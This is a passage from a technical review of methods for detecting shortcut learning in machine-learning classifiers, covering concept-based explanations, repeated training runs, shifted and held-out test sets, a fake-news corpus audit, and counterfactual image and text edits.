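In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) did this for recordings. They planted shortcuts by choosing which clips to include. In one training set, every clip of applause also contained laughter, and no clip of the other four sounds did. To explain a prediction, their method silences short stretches of the clip to find which ones affect the prediction most, then keeps only those. Six audio-language models describe what remains, and another language model extracts up to five recurring concepts per class from the descriptions of 30 clips. A concept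 counts if at least three of the six models support it.

Bolaños and colleagues also tested the classifiers on clips without the planted sound to find out which shortcuts the models had learned. The figures are the average of recall for the target sound and recall for all other sounds, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Target | Planted sound | Recall with planted sound | Recall without it | Related concept found |
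|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | Laughter |
| Car | Male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | Male speech |
| Liquid | Female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | Speaking |
| Bird | Wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | Continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | None |

Four classifiers had learned the shortcut. The method identified three of the planted sounds clearly and one vaguely, and it correctly reported no clock for the fifth classifier. This is the best evidence for the objection, because the training sets contained no conflict examples. An analyst studying errors on held-out clips from the same source could not have found one where the laughter and the label conflicted.

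However, the explanations also rely on out-of-distribution inputs. The original source would not produce a clip with stretches of silence cut into it, and silencing the laughter while leaving the applause is a small experiment on the classifier.

Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, but they looked only for the planted sounds. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also returned "beep", "explosion" and "crowd noise". The first two were probably misdescriptions of clipped music and of the applause itself, but crowd noise was present in most of the clips. A developer who did not know what had been planted would have to investigate all three, then decide whether crowd noise is a shortcut or part of what applause sounds like.

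Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, start with an image attribute that the analyst already suspects. They compare heat maps from three models: the one under examination, one that predicts the attribute, and a reference model trained on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced. They divide each heat map into a grid and rank the squares by importance. Then they calculate the correlation between the examined model's ranking and the attribute model's, after removing what the reference model's ranking explains. A high correlation suggests that the examined model uses the parts of the image that show the attribute. Finally, they group images with similar patterns.

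They applied this to five datasets, including Waterbirds, whose designers planted the background cue, and CheXpert, which has no planted cue. Within the same dataset, they found several distinct patterns with different error rates, which the 2025 method would have averaged into one. But the method can only locate a shortcut that someone already suspects. It also needs a reference model trained on a balanced set, and no such set exists if the attribute and the label always coincide.

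### Training the same model again

A developer can train a model several times, changing only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. The resulting models may not be interchangeable, even if they score almost the same on held-out data.

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a broader successor to SNLI. Each time, they tested it on held-out MNLI pairs and on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis made of the same words. This fails on HANS pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second.

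On MNLI, every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent, and two runs gave the same answer to 93.1 per cent of the questions on average. But accuracy on the pairs that swap subject and object ranged from 0 to 66 per cent.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues found the same pattern in several fields. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

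| Study and task | Runs | Usual test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy and colleagues, inference | 100 | 83.6–84.8% correct | 0–66% correct on subject-object swaps |
| D'Amour and colleagues, sentence similarity | 100 | 0.87–0.90 correlation with human scores | 0.30–0.70 correlation with the gender balance of occupations |
| D'Amour and colleagues, pronouns | 100 | 96.0–96.5% correct | 0.26–0.51 correlation with the gender balance of occupations |
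| D'Amour and colleagues, photographs | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | 19.7% correct on pixelated images, standard deviation 2.4 points |

In the two gender tests, a higher correlation means the model relies more on gender stereotypes about jobs. Accuracy on the usual test did not reliably predict this correlation. In another experiment, two classifiers for diabetic eye disease had nearly identical calibration on images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different calibration on images from a fifth.

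The differences don't show up on the usual test because it contains too few of the inputs where they matter. If two models give different answers only on a set R of inputs, their accuracies can differ by at most P(R), the frequency of those inputs in the test data. If one MNLI pair in 200 were a subject-object swap, getting 66 per cent of the swaps right instead of none would raise total accuracy by only a third of a percentage point. Training selects models by their average loss on such data, so which of the two it produces depends largely on chance.

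D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a standard epidemic model, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. It is 0.3 a day if β is 0.5 and D is 5 days, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10 days. These two epidemics cannot be distinguished from early counts, however accurate, but the first peaks with 23 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with 40 per cent.

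McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pre-trained BERT weights and guessed that repeating the pre-training would increase the variation between runs. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) confirms this. On HANS pairs that contradict the shortcuts, two models agreed 88 per cent of the time if they shared their pre-training and 82 per cent if they did not. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that training BERT on the task for more than ten passes through the data, instead of the three that McCoy and colleagues used, significantly improves its HANS results. Some of the low scores therefore reflect short training.

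Repeated training can miss the shortcuts that help in-distribution accuracy most. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecified failures from structural ones, in which the best in-distribution predictor has to use the shortcut. Their examples of structural failures include reliance on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious skin lesions. Every training run that approaches the best predictor will learn such a shortcut. A hundred classifiers trained on the coloured digits would all follow colour and agree with one another, even on shifted inputs. Although disagreement between runs shows that the training data do not fully determine what a model learns, the models may be unsound even when they agree.

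### The order in which a model learns its examples

Developers can also monitor training. *Inference Dynamics* (2026), like Nam and colleagues, describes shortcuts as easier to learn than the intended task. If so, a model should learn the examples that fit the shortcut first and struggle longer with the conflict examples. Just Train Twice, a widely used method, relies on this. It trains a model once to identify difficult examples, then trains again with more weight on them.

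This has an advantage over ordinary error analysis. A large network often ends up fitting all its training examples, which leaves no training errors to examine, but it still makes errors early in training. The training set is also usually much larger than the test set. If 0.1 per cent of examples contradict the shortcut, a training set of 100,000 contains about 100 of them, while a test set of 10,000 contains about ten.

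But an example can also be hard to learn because its label is wrong, its subject is rare or its image is blurred. The feature a model learns first may be the one to keep, as in the colour world. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, points out that methods such as Just Train Twice still need group labels for training or validation, so somebody must already have identified the shortcut. When no example contradicts the shortcut, the order of learning cannot reveal one.

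### From suspicion to confirmation

To confirm that a model relies on a feature, an analyst needs a result that would differ if the model ignored the feature. Neither a hypothesis-only score nor the heat maps that highlighted the tag in normal models meet this standard. Disagreement between runs and slow learning of certain examples can help the analyst decide where to look, but they do not identify the feature. Concept scores come closer, but only for visible signals that the analyst can already name. The spurious score meets the standard because it measures how the model responds when the signal is added to an image.

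Alavi combines the two steps in a method called PEEL. In one version, it collects images that the model gets wrong or barely gets right. Without labels, it uses images on which the model has low confidence or two training runs disagree. It compares descriptions of these with descriptions of the training images that the model classifies most confidently, and a language model turns the differences into guesses about the shortcut. PEEL then tests each guess by editing images. It compares the effect with that of a similar but irrelevant edit, such as swapping one background for another of the same type, because almost any large change would affect images chosen for their extreme scores.

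When Alavi supplied a library of exact edits for the benchmarks' known shortcuts, PEEL picked the right ones. Its retrained models outperformed methods that use group labels, both on Waterbirds and on a similar benchmark. With automatically generated edits, PEEL beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with the exact edits.

Before any editing starts, the language model discards guesses about the object itself and keeps those about its surroundings. This filter determines which features count as spurious, and it relies on knowledge that the images do not contain. In the colour world, if the filter wrongly treated colour as irrelevant to the object, it would keep the guess that the model being tested relies on colour. The edits would correctly confirm that guess, and retraining would then remove the feature worth keeping.

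## Test data from a shifted distribution

If an archive contains too few examples that contradict a shortcut, a developer can look for test data in which they are more common. In a useful shifted test set, the suspected shortcut S has a different relation to the label Y than in training, while the core feature C has the same one. With P for the training distribution and Q for the test distribution,

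Q(Y | S) ≠ P(Y | S) and Q(Y | C) = P(Y | C).

The first condition makes reliance on the shortcut show up as errors. The second rules out the explanation that the task itself has changed.

### How far the data must shift

A small shift may not be enough to expose a shortcut. In the training data for the coloured digits, shape matches the label 75 per cent of the time and colour 85 per cent. Suppose a model follows colour on a random fraction r of the images and shape on the rest. Its in-distribution accuracy is 0.75 + 0.10r. If colour matches the label with probability m in the test set, its test accuracy is 0.75 + (m − 0.75)r, which still rises with r as long as m is above 0.75.

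| Colour matches label in test set | Accuracy, following colour | Accuracy, following shape | Change in test accuracy per point gained in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (as in training) | 85% | 75% | +1.0 |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | +0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | −2.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | −6.5 |

At 80 per cent the test set has shifted, but the model that follows colour still does better than the one that follows shape. The ranking reverses only when colour predicts the label less well than shape does. Experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) fit this pattern. Standard methods stayed accurate on coloured digits as long as colour correlated with the label in the usual direction, and did badly when the correlation was reversed.

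We need outside knowledge to determine whether the second condition holds. In the colour world, the better model would score lower on the same recoloured test set.

### Three sources of shifted data

To make *rebalanced data*, the developer resamples the original archive until the shortcut no longer predicts the label, as in the official Waterbirds test set. A model that misclassifies every conflict example and 5 per cent of the rest has an error rate of 5.1 per cent if conflict examples make up 0.1 per cent of the data, and 52.5 per cent if they make up half. But an archive of 10,000 images with 0.1 per cent conflict examples would contain only about ten of them, enough for a balanced set of about twenty images. Rebalancing also requires labels for the shortcut, so someone must already suspect it.

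Testing on *held-out sources* does not require the developer to suspect a particular shortcut. The developer trains on all sources but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models, using 18 public datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that identified one of those datasets also revealed the label. The main classifier had an AUC of 0.996 on an ordinary split, but 0.912 when the test prompts came from a dataset left out of training. It therefore misranked about one in 11 pairs of a malicious and a harmless prompt, compared with one in 250 on the ordinary split. On the six datasets that came with their own test split, holding out the whole dataset lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 percentage points.

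*External data* come from a separate project, often with other equipment, authors or labelling rules. They can expose shortcuts that all the developer's own sources share. But so much changes at once that lower accuracy may not be due to a shortcut, and the second condition becomes harder to defend.

Ordinary error analysis works once the test data contains the failures, as it did when Domino found the green triangles in images from outside the training distribution. But data from new sources helps only if the shortcut's relationship to the label is different there.

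### An audit of a fake-news corpus

Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, applied several of these tests to a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors. The dataset contains 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Because the publisher determines the label, a model can do well by recognising publishers without judging whether an article is true.

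Verma measured performance mainly by F1, which combines precision (the share of articles flagged as fake that are fake) and recall (the share of fake articles that the model flags). A low value of either pulls the score down, and a perfect score is 1. A partial-input baseline given only the subject field scored 1.000, because two of the subject labels appeared only on genuine articles and the other six only on fake ones.

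Removing the obvious clues made little difference. Verma removed the metadata, the agency's name, which appeared in 99 per cent of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones, and duplicates (about a fifth of the test articles had also been in the training set). These steps lowered the F1 of a simple word-count model only from 0.994 to 0.981. Also deleting the 1,000 most informative words left it at 0.926. The words that counted most included "said" and the names of weekdays for genuine articles, and "video" and "featured image" for fake ones. The remaining clue was a writing style spread over thousands of words, which no filter could remove.

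Verma then compared the best linear word-count model with DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, on three different splits of the cleaned articles. The first was the usual random split. The second used the most recent articles for testing. The third used different subject labels for training and testing, so the genuine articles were about politics in the training set and world news in the test set.

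| Test articles | Model | F1 | Average precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Linear | 0.991 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Random split | DistilBERT | 0.999 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Later period | Linear | 0.977 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| Later period | DistilBERT | 0.992 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |
| New topics | Linear | 0.807 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
| New topics | DistilBERT | 0.259 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |

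Average precision measures how well a model ranks fake articles above genuine ones, regardless of the threshold for flagging an article. On new topics, it fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the linear model.

An error analyst would have had almost nothing to study on the random split, where DistilBERT's precision and recall imply about five mistakes in 7,766 articles. On new topics, it flagged about 77 per cent of the genuine articles as fake, roughly 7,500 mistakes. The validation set did not expose this failure because it came from the training topics, and DistilBERT's F1 on it was 0.9995. Verma repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and each time the validation score was close to 1, while F1 on new topics averaged 0.26.

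Verma concludes that DistilBERT learned the publishers' styles more sharply than the linear model did, and that its performance dropped more when style stopped being informative. The first claim is plausible, but the second does not quite fit the test, because the world-news articles also came from Reuters and a model that had learned the agency's general style should have recognised them. DistilBERT probably relied on something narrower, such as how Reuters writes about politics. Testing on later articles did not reveal this because the publishers and their styles had hardly changed.

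To remove the link with these publishers altogether, Verma trained the models on the full collection and tested them on LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. Two linear models and DistilBERT had AUCs between 0.54 and 0.57, barely better than guessing. All three were less accurate than always answering "real", which is right 56 per cent of the time.

This is strong evidence that the models cannot judge whether a statement is true, but weaker evidence about which shortcut they used. LIAR's statements average 18 words and the articles about 415, as Verma acknowledges, so even a model that had learned something useful about articles might fail on the short statements.

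### Loss of discrimination and changed class proportions

The test on new topics also changed the proportion of fake articles, from 46.1 to 11.9 per cent. This affects F1 even if the model is as good as before. Let π be the share of articles that are fake, t the share of fake articles that the model flags, and u the share of genuine articles that it flags. Then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)u).

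When fake articles become rarer, π falls and false alarms make up a larger share of what the model flags. To separate the two effects, Verma removed genuine articles from the test set at random until 46.1 per cent of the remaining articles were fake. The linear model's F1 rose from 0.807 to 0.943. Verma therefore attributes most of the original fall in F1 to the class proportions and to a flagging threshold that no longer suited them.

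The formula suggests a different reading. The published counts imply that the linear model flagged 0.6 per cent of genuine articles on the random split and 5.5 per cent on new topics, while t fell from 98.8 to 95.0 per cent. Combining each pair of rates with each class proportion gives four values of F1.

| Error rates of the linear model | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| As on the random split | 0.99 | 0.97 |
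| As on new topics | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Changing only the class proportions lowers the score by about two points, and changing only the error rates lowers it by about five. Changing both lowers it by 18, more than twice the sum of the separate drops, because a ninefold increase in false alarms lowers the score far more when genuine articles outnumber fake ones by seven to one.

Restoring the proportions raised DistilBERT's F1 only to 0.689. Choosing the best threshold on the test data, without restoring the proportions, raised it to 0.802. The model still ranked most articles correctly, but its original threshold worked poorly on new topics. A developer would need labelled articles on those topics to find a better one.

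Average precision depends on the class proportions, although Verma treats it as if it did not. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of fake articles, so some of the 5.2-point and 12.9-point drops may come from fake articles being rarer. The AUC does not depend on the proportions, and it fell by 1.2 points for the linear model and 3.5 for DistilBERT, so the comparison between the models holds.

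### A chest X-ray classifier at a second hospital

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues combined rebalanced and external data by also testing their CheXpert classifiers on the NIH images. Each test set had 300 collapsed lungs and 300 controls without drains. Only the number of collapsed lungs with a drain varied. The table gives the average AUC of the classifiers trained on the most data.

| Collapsed lungs with a drain | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on NIH images |
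|---|---|---|
| All | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Moving to the second hospital lowered the AUC by about 4 points for collapsed lungs with drains and by 11 points for those without. The drain still helped the classifiers there, because doctors at both hospitals treat collapsed lungs the same way. If four in five collapsed lungs have a drain, as in the original NIH test images, the table implies an overall AUC of about 0.83 on CheXpert and 0.78 on the NIH images. A developer who saw only those two figures might blame the five-point difference on the scanners, and would not learn that the AUC on the NIH images was about 0.66 for collapsed lungs without drains.

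The NIH results varied by about three points when the team resampled the training images, so the differences are approximate. None of the controls had drains, so the test also could not measure how often the classifiers mistake a drain for a collapse.

### External test sets that share the shortcut

In question answering, researchers often train a model on one dataset and test it on another. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked whether such tests identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. They took five widely used models trained on SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a phrase from a given passage, and trained several more themselves.

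They ranked the models once by accuracy on five external datasets and once by reliance on known shortcuts, such as picking a phrase close to words from the question. To measure reliance on a shortcut, they divided SQuAD's own validation questions by whether the shortcut gives the right answer, then calculated how much each model's accuracy dropped on the questions the shortcut could not solve. They averaged the results over five shortcuts.

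The rankings were compared with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column of the table gives the average drop in accuracy when SQuAD's shortcuts do not apply, for a model trained on the dataset in that row.

| Dataset | Agreement with robustness to shortcuts (τ) | Reliance on shortcuts after training on it |
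|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.87 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.78 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

Two of the external datasets were much worse guides than SQuAD's own validation set. Natural Questions had a τ of 0.09, which means that ranking models on it put only about 55 per cent of pairs in the right order. Choosing the top model on NewsQA or Natural Questions could raise average reliance on shortcuts by 23 per cent.

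The last column shows that the datasets share shortcuts. Models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD did, so those shortcuts must work well on TriviaQA and SearchQA too. A model can therefore score well on a shifted test set by using the shortcut that the test was supposed to expose.

Sharing does not explain everything, though. Training on TriviaQA encourages shortcuts more than training on most of the other datasets, yet TriviaQA was the best guide when used for testing. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the unusual format of the passages in SearchQA and Natural Questions distorts their results, but did not establish this. With so few models, moderate differences in τ could also be due to chance.

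### Averages that hide failing subsets

A shifted test set may include examples that contradict a shortcut and still give a misleading overall accuracy. Suppose one in five of its examples contradicts the shortcut. Model A is right on 85 per cent of the ordinary examples and 60 per cent of the contradicting ones, while model B is right on 95 per cent and 40 per cent. B scores 84 per cent overall and A scores 80 per cent, although B is 20 points worse where the shortcut fails.

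Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such subsets without knowing the shortcut. They train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data, measure each one's in-distribution accuracy, and record which shifted examples it gets right. OODSelect then searches for a subset of a chosen size S on which the models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. It gives every example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

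corr(in-distribution accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)².

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. With thousands of examples, a search could find such a pattern by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues measured the final correlation on models not used in the search.

Models trained on four collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image showed any abnormality were tested on a fifth. The correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the fifth collection was 0.86 over the whole collection but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images. For animals photographed by automatic cameras, the correlation was 0.89 over all images from a new location and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The table gives the largest subset found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The shares are calculated from the counts.

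| Shifted test set | Examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments, other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs, new collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
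| Animals, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects, sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

The correlation stayed positive on random subsets, so the smaller test set was not the cause. The correlation was near zero on the examples that most models got wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues take this as evidence that OODSelect finds the effects of shortcuts, not just hard or mislabelled examples.

The second control does not rule out wrong labels. In a task with two classes, a model is marked wrong when it classifies a mislabelled image correctly, so better models score lower on such images, and this produces a negative correlation without any shortcut. That correlation can't show up on examples that almost every model misses, because the models' scores on them hardly differ. Mistakes are likely in chest X-ray labels that software extracted from reports. They could account for part of the effect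 but probably not all of it, since the selected X-rays also differed from the rest in the patients' sex and race and in how often they showed medical devices.

OODSelect also gives the analyst a list of examples without an explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues used language and vision models to describe what the selected images had in common, but the descriptions were inconsistent. The search requires labels for the shifted data and up to 4,200 trained models, although the researchers have published the subsets for others to use.

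### Do in-distribution and shifted accuracy rise together?

These results bear on a dispute about whether harmful shortcuts are common. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models on pairs of ordinary and shifted test sets, including photographs and satellite images. Models that did better on the ordinary set usually did better on the shifted one, and the points lay close to a straight line after the accuracies were rescaled to spread out values near 0 and 100 per cent. If shortcuts often raised in-distribution accuracy at the expense of shifted accuracy, we would expect the line to slope downwards at least sometimes.

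One reply is that the benchmarks contain the wrong kind of shift. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen et al., 2025) argues that the benchmarks' spurious correlations change too little to do harm. The coloured digits with an 80 per cent match are an example of a shift this mild.

A second reply is that earlier studies compared models that were too similar. Teney, Lin and colleagues argue this in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, where they found downward slopes on the tissue slides and on four of five further datasets. For the slides, they took ten pre-trained networks and retrained only the last layer of each, with different random seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained thousands of last layers with an extra penalty that pushed them to rely on different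 features. As in-distribution accuracy rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. The decline disappeared when they kept only the models trained without the penalty for ten passes and plotted all the networks together.

The digits example helps reconcile the two sides. Suppose models also differ in k, their accuracy when they follow shape. A model's accuracy is then (1 − r)k + 0.85r in-distribution and (1 − r)k + mr on the shifted set. A higher k raises both. If k is below 0.85 but above m, a higher r raises in-distribution accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy. On the same two test sets, models that differ mostly in k will therefore show a rising line, and models that differ mostly in r will show a falling one. A rising line doesn't show that the models ignore the shortcut, since they may all rely on it to the same degree.

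Label noise also affects whether in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data rise together. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on coloured digits until they fitted every training label. The two accuracies rose together when none or 15 per cent of the labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions at 20 and 25 per cent. In an experiment on satellite images with more than 400 models, the correlation was negative when half the labels were noisy and the models had memorised them, but positive without noise or when training stopped before the models had memorised everything.

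Sanyal and colleagues explain that a model can fit wrong labels only by using features unrelated to the task, and that shifts in many such features add up. More data may not help, because a larger training set contains more wrong labels to memorise. In their simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. In their image experiments, a spurious correlation without label noise did not reverse the slope, which gives some support to Miller and colleagues.

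### Choosing a model by its validation score

Developers usually train several models and keep the one that does best on validation data. Baek, Jiang and colleagues describe accuracy on the line as useful for this, since the model with the best in-distribution score is then likely to do best on shifted data too. Where the line slopes downwards, developers who select this way would keep a model that does worse on shifted data, such as the digit classifier that follows colour, or DistilBERT for detecting fake news on new topics. Teney and colleagues add that researchers who select models this way can't discover the trade-off, because they discard the models that would reveal it.

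*Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) reports the results of a competition held that year to map building damage after disasters. The winner on held-out data from familiar disasters scored 0.513 on that data but 0.069 on two disasters that nobody had seen during development. Teams' rankings on the two tests had a correlation of only 0.35. Shortcuts may not be the only cause, because teams could also tune their models to the first test by submitting up to 20 entries a day.

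The second-placed team had checked its model on a disaster left out of training. Its validation score dropped from 0.267 to 0.148, so the team had reason to expect a lower score on the shifted test data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that any method for handling new distributions is incomplete without a rule for selecting models. In its comparison of nine methods under the same conditions, carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as the best of them. But if the benchmarks lacked harmful shifts, that result is weak evidence of how the methods cope with shortcuts.

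Validation on a left-out source helps only if that source differs from the training data in the way that will matter in use. Verma would still have preferred DistilBERT after validating on the later articles, where its F1 was 0.992, against 0.977 for the linear model. The linear model did better only on the new topics. Once developers have used a shifted set to choose between models, the chosen model's score on that set is biased upward, so they need another shifted set for the final test.

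## Counterfactual test data

A drop in accuracy on a shifted test set can have several causes, because many things change at once. A *counterfactual pair* is two inputs that differ in a single feature, while everything that should decide the label stays the same. One example is an X-ray with a chest drain and a copy with the drain erased. If the model's output differs between the two, the model relies on the drain, provided that erasing it changed nothing else in the image.

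Error analysis can't show whether a model relies on a shortcut, because it only compares outputs with labels. A counterfactual test compares the model's outputs on an image and an edited copy, so it needs no label and works equally well on images that the model classifies correctly. It also works when no example contradicts the shortcut. In the task with orange triangles and green squares, a classifier that follows colour and one that follows shape agree on every in-distribution image, but if a single orange triangle is painted green, only the colour classifier changes its output. Instead of searching thousands of test images for ten rare conflict examples, an analyst could make ten by editing any ten images.

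The thesis about in-distribution errors still holds, because the edited images are not in-distribution data.

### Flip rate and average change

Let xᵢ be an original input, xᵢ′ its edited version and p the model's probability for one class. Over N pairs, the two usual measures are

flip rate = (number of pairs with different predicted labels) / N

mean absolute change = (1/N) Σᵢ |p(xᵢ) − p(xᵢ′)|.

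*Belief-Sim* (2026) uses language models to simulate how susceptible different groups are to misinformation. It reports that one fully fine-tuned model changed its answer on 11 per cent of examples when a shortcut was removed. A version of the same model with only its output head trained did not change any of its answers.

The coloured digits show how the measures work. For an image with shape 1 and colour 1, the best in-distribution predictor f* gives label 1 a probability of 0.944. Changing only the colour lowers this probability by 0.60, to 0.346, and flips the predicted label, although the original prediction was probably right. The table gives the results of the same calculation for three models across all images.

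| Model | Error rate | Flip rate, colour edited | Mean absolute change, colour edited | Flip rate, shape edited | Mean absolute change, shape edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 15% | 100% | 0.70 | 0% | 0 |
| Uses only shape | 25% | 0% | 0 | 100% | 0.50 |
| f* | 15% | 100% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.29 |

The first and third models predict the same label for every image, so their errors and flip rates are identical. The change in probability shows that f* also uses shape, but never enough to alter its predicted label.

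An analyst can also keep the sign of each change. The rises and falls from recolouring cancel out over all the digits, so it is best to average the edits that add the feature separately from those that remove it.

### Edits by hand

The first large collections of edited test data came from language research, where a person can rewrite a sentence in a minute or two. Many of these edits change what decides the label and leave the possible shortcut in place, rather than the other way round. A sound model should therefore change its answer, while a model that follows the shortcut will not.

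In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) called a group of such edits around one test example a *contrast set*. One example pairs a photograph with a true sentence about two chow dogs facing each other. Replacing the dogs with cats, or "two" with "three", makes the sentence false but leaves most of its wording unchanged. The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and estimate that one person can produce about 1,000 edited examples in a week. Models scored up to 25 per cent lower on the contrast sets than on the original tests. The researchers warn that a good score proves little, because nobody can write out every small change that matters.

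*Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) applied the idea to natural language inference. In one set of edits, people rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the label changed. A model trained on 500,000 original pairs was right on 90.4 per cent of the originals and 54.3 per cent of the pairs with a rewritten premise. A model given only the hypothesis gets 69 per cent of the originals right. Its answer can't change with the premise, so with two rewritten premises per original, one for each of the other labels, it would be right on only about 15 per cent of the rewritten pairs. The full model evidently used the premises too, but often not well enough to get the label right.

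When the two examples in a pair have different right answers, a model can change its prediction between them and still get both wrong. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) therefore reports two rates, the share of pairs on which the model's predictions differ and the share on which both are correct. If the first is 70 per cent and the second 50 per cent, the model got 20 per cent of the pairs backwards.

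*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) notes that workers who edit examples by following simple patterns may change only a few of the core features. A contrast set made this way tests the model only on those features.

### Generated images

Erasing a drain from an X-ray by hand takes skill, and inserting a realistic one takes more. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, automated both with a method called FastDiME. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps, and a classifier that recognises the shortcut. To remove a drain, FastDiME does the following:

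1. It adds noise to the X-ray, stopping well short of pure noise.
2. It removes the noise step by step. At each step it estimates the finished image and adjusts it so that the classifier no longer detects a drain, with a penalty for departing from the original.
3. From halfway through, it restores the original wherever the two images hardly differ, which keeps the edit local.

An earlier method generated a complete new image at every step. Estimating the image instead cut the time for 1,000 photographs of faces from 12 hours to 46 minutes.

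To check that the pairs measure reliance on the shortcut, Weng and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which 100, 75 or 50 per cent of the positive examples had the shortcut. At 50 per cent the data were balanced, so the shortcut carried no information about the label. They then added or removed the shortcut in a balanced set of test images. The table gives the mean absolute change in predicted probability.

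| Shortcut | Label | 100% | 75% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Collapsed lung | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Pacemaker | Enlarged heart | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Ruler in the picture | Malignant skin lesion | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Smile | Age group | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The change grows with the correlation in all four tasks. For drains, however, in-distribution AUC made the classifier look better, rising from 0.70 with balanced training data to 0.98 with a perfect correlation. The classifier trained with the perfect correlation scored only 0.65 on balanced test images. That drop alone would not identify the drain as the cause, since any other feature correlated with drains could produce it.

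A classifier trained on balanced data (50 per cent) has little reason to use pacemakers, yet the edits moved its output by 0.12 on average, almost as much as at 75 per cent. Most of this change is probably a side effect of generating the image, but a change this large is a problem for anyone with only one classifier to test. The signed changes separate the two cases better. Adding or removing a pacemaker shifted the balanced classifier's average probability by 0.02 or less, while removing one at 75 per cent lowered it by 0.14.

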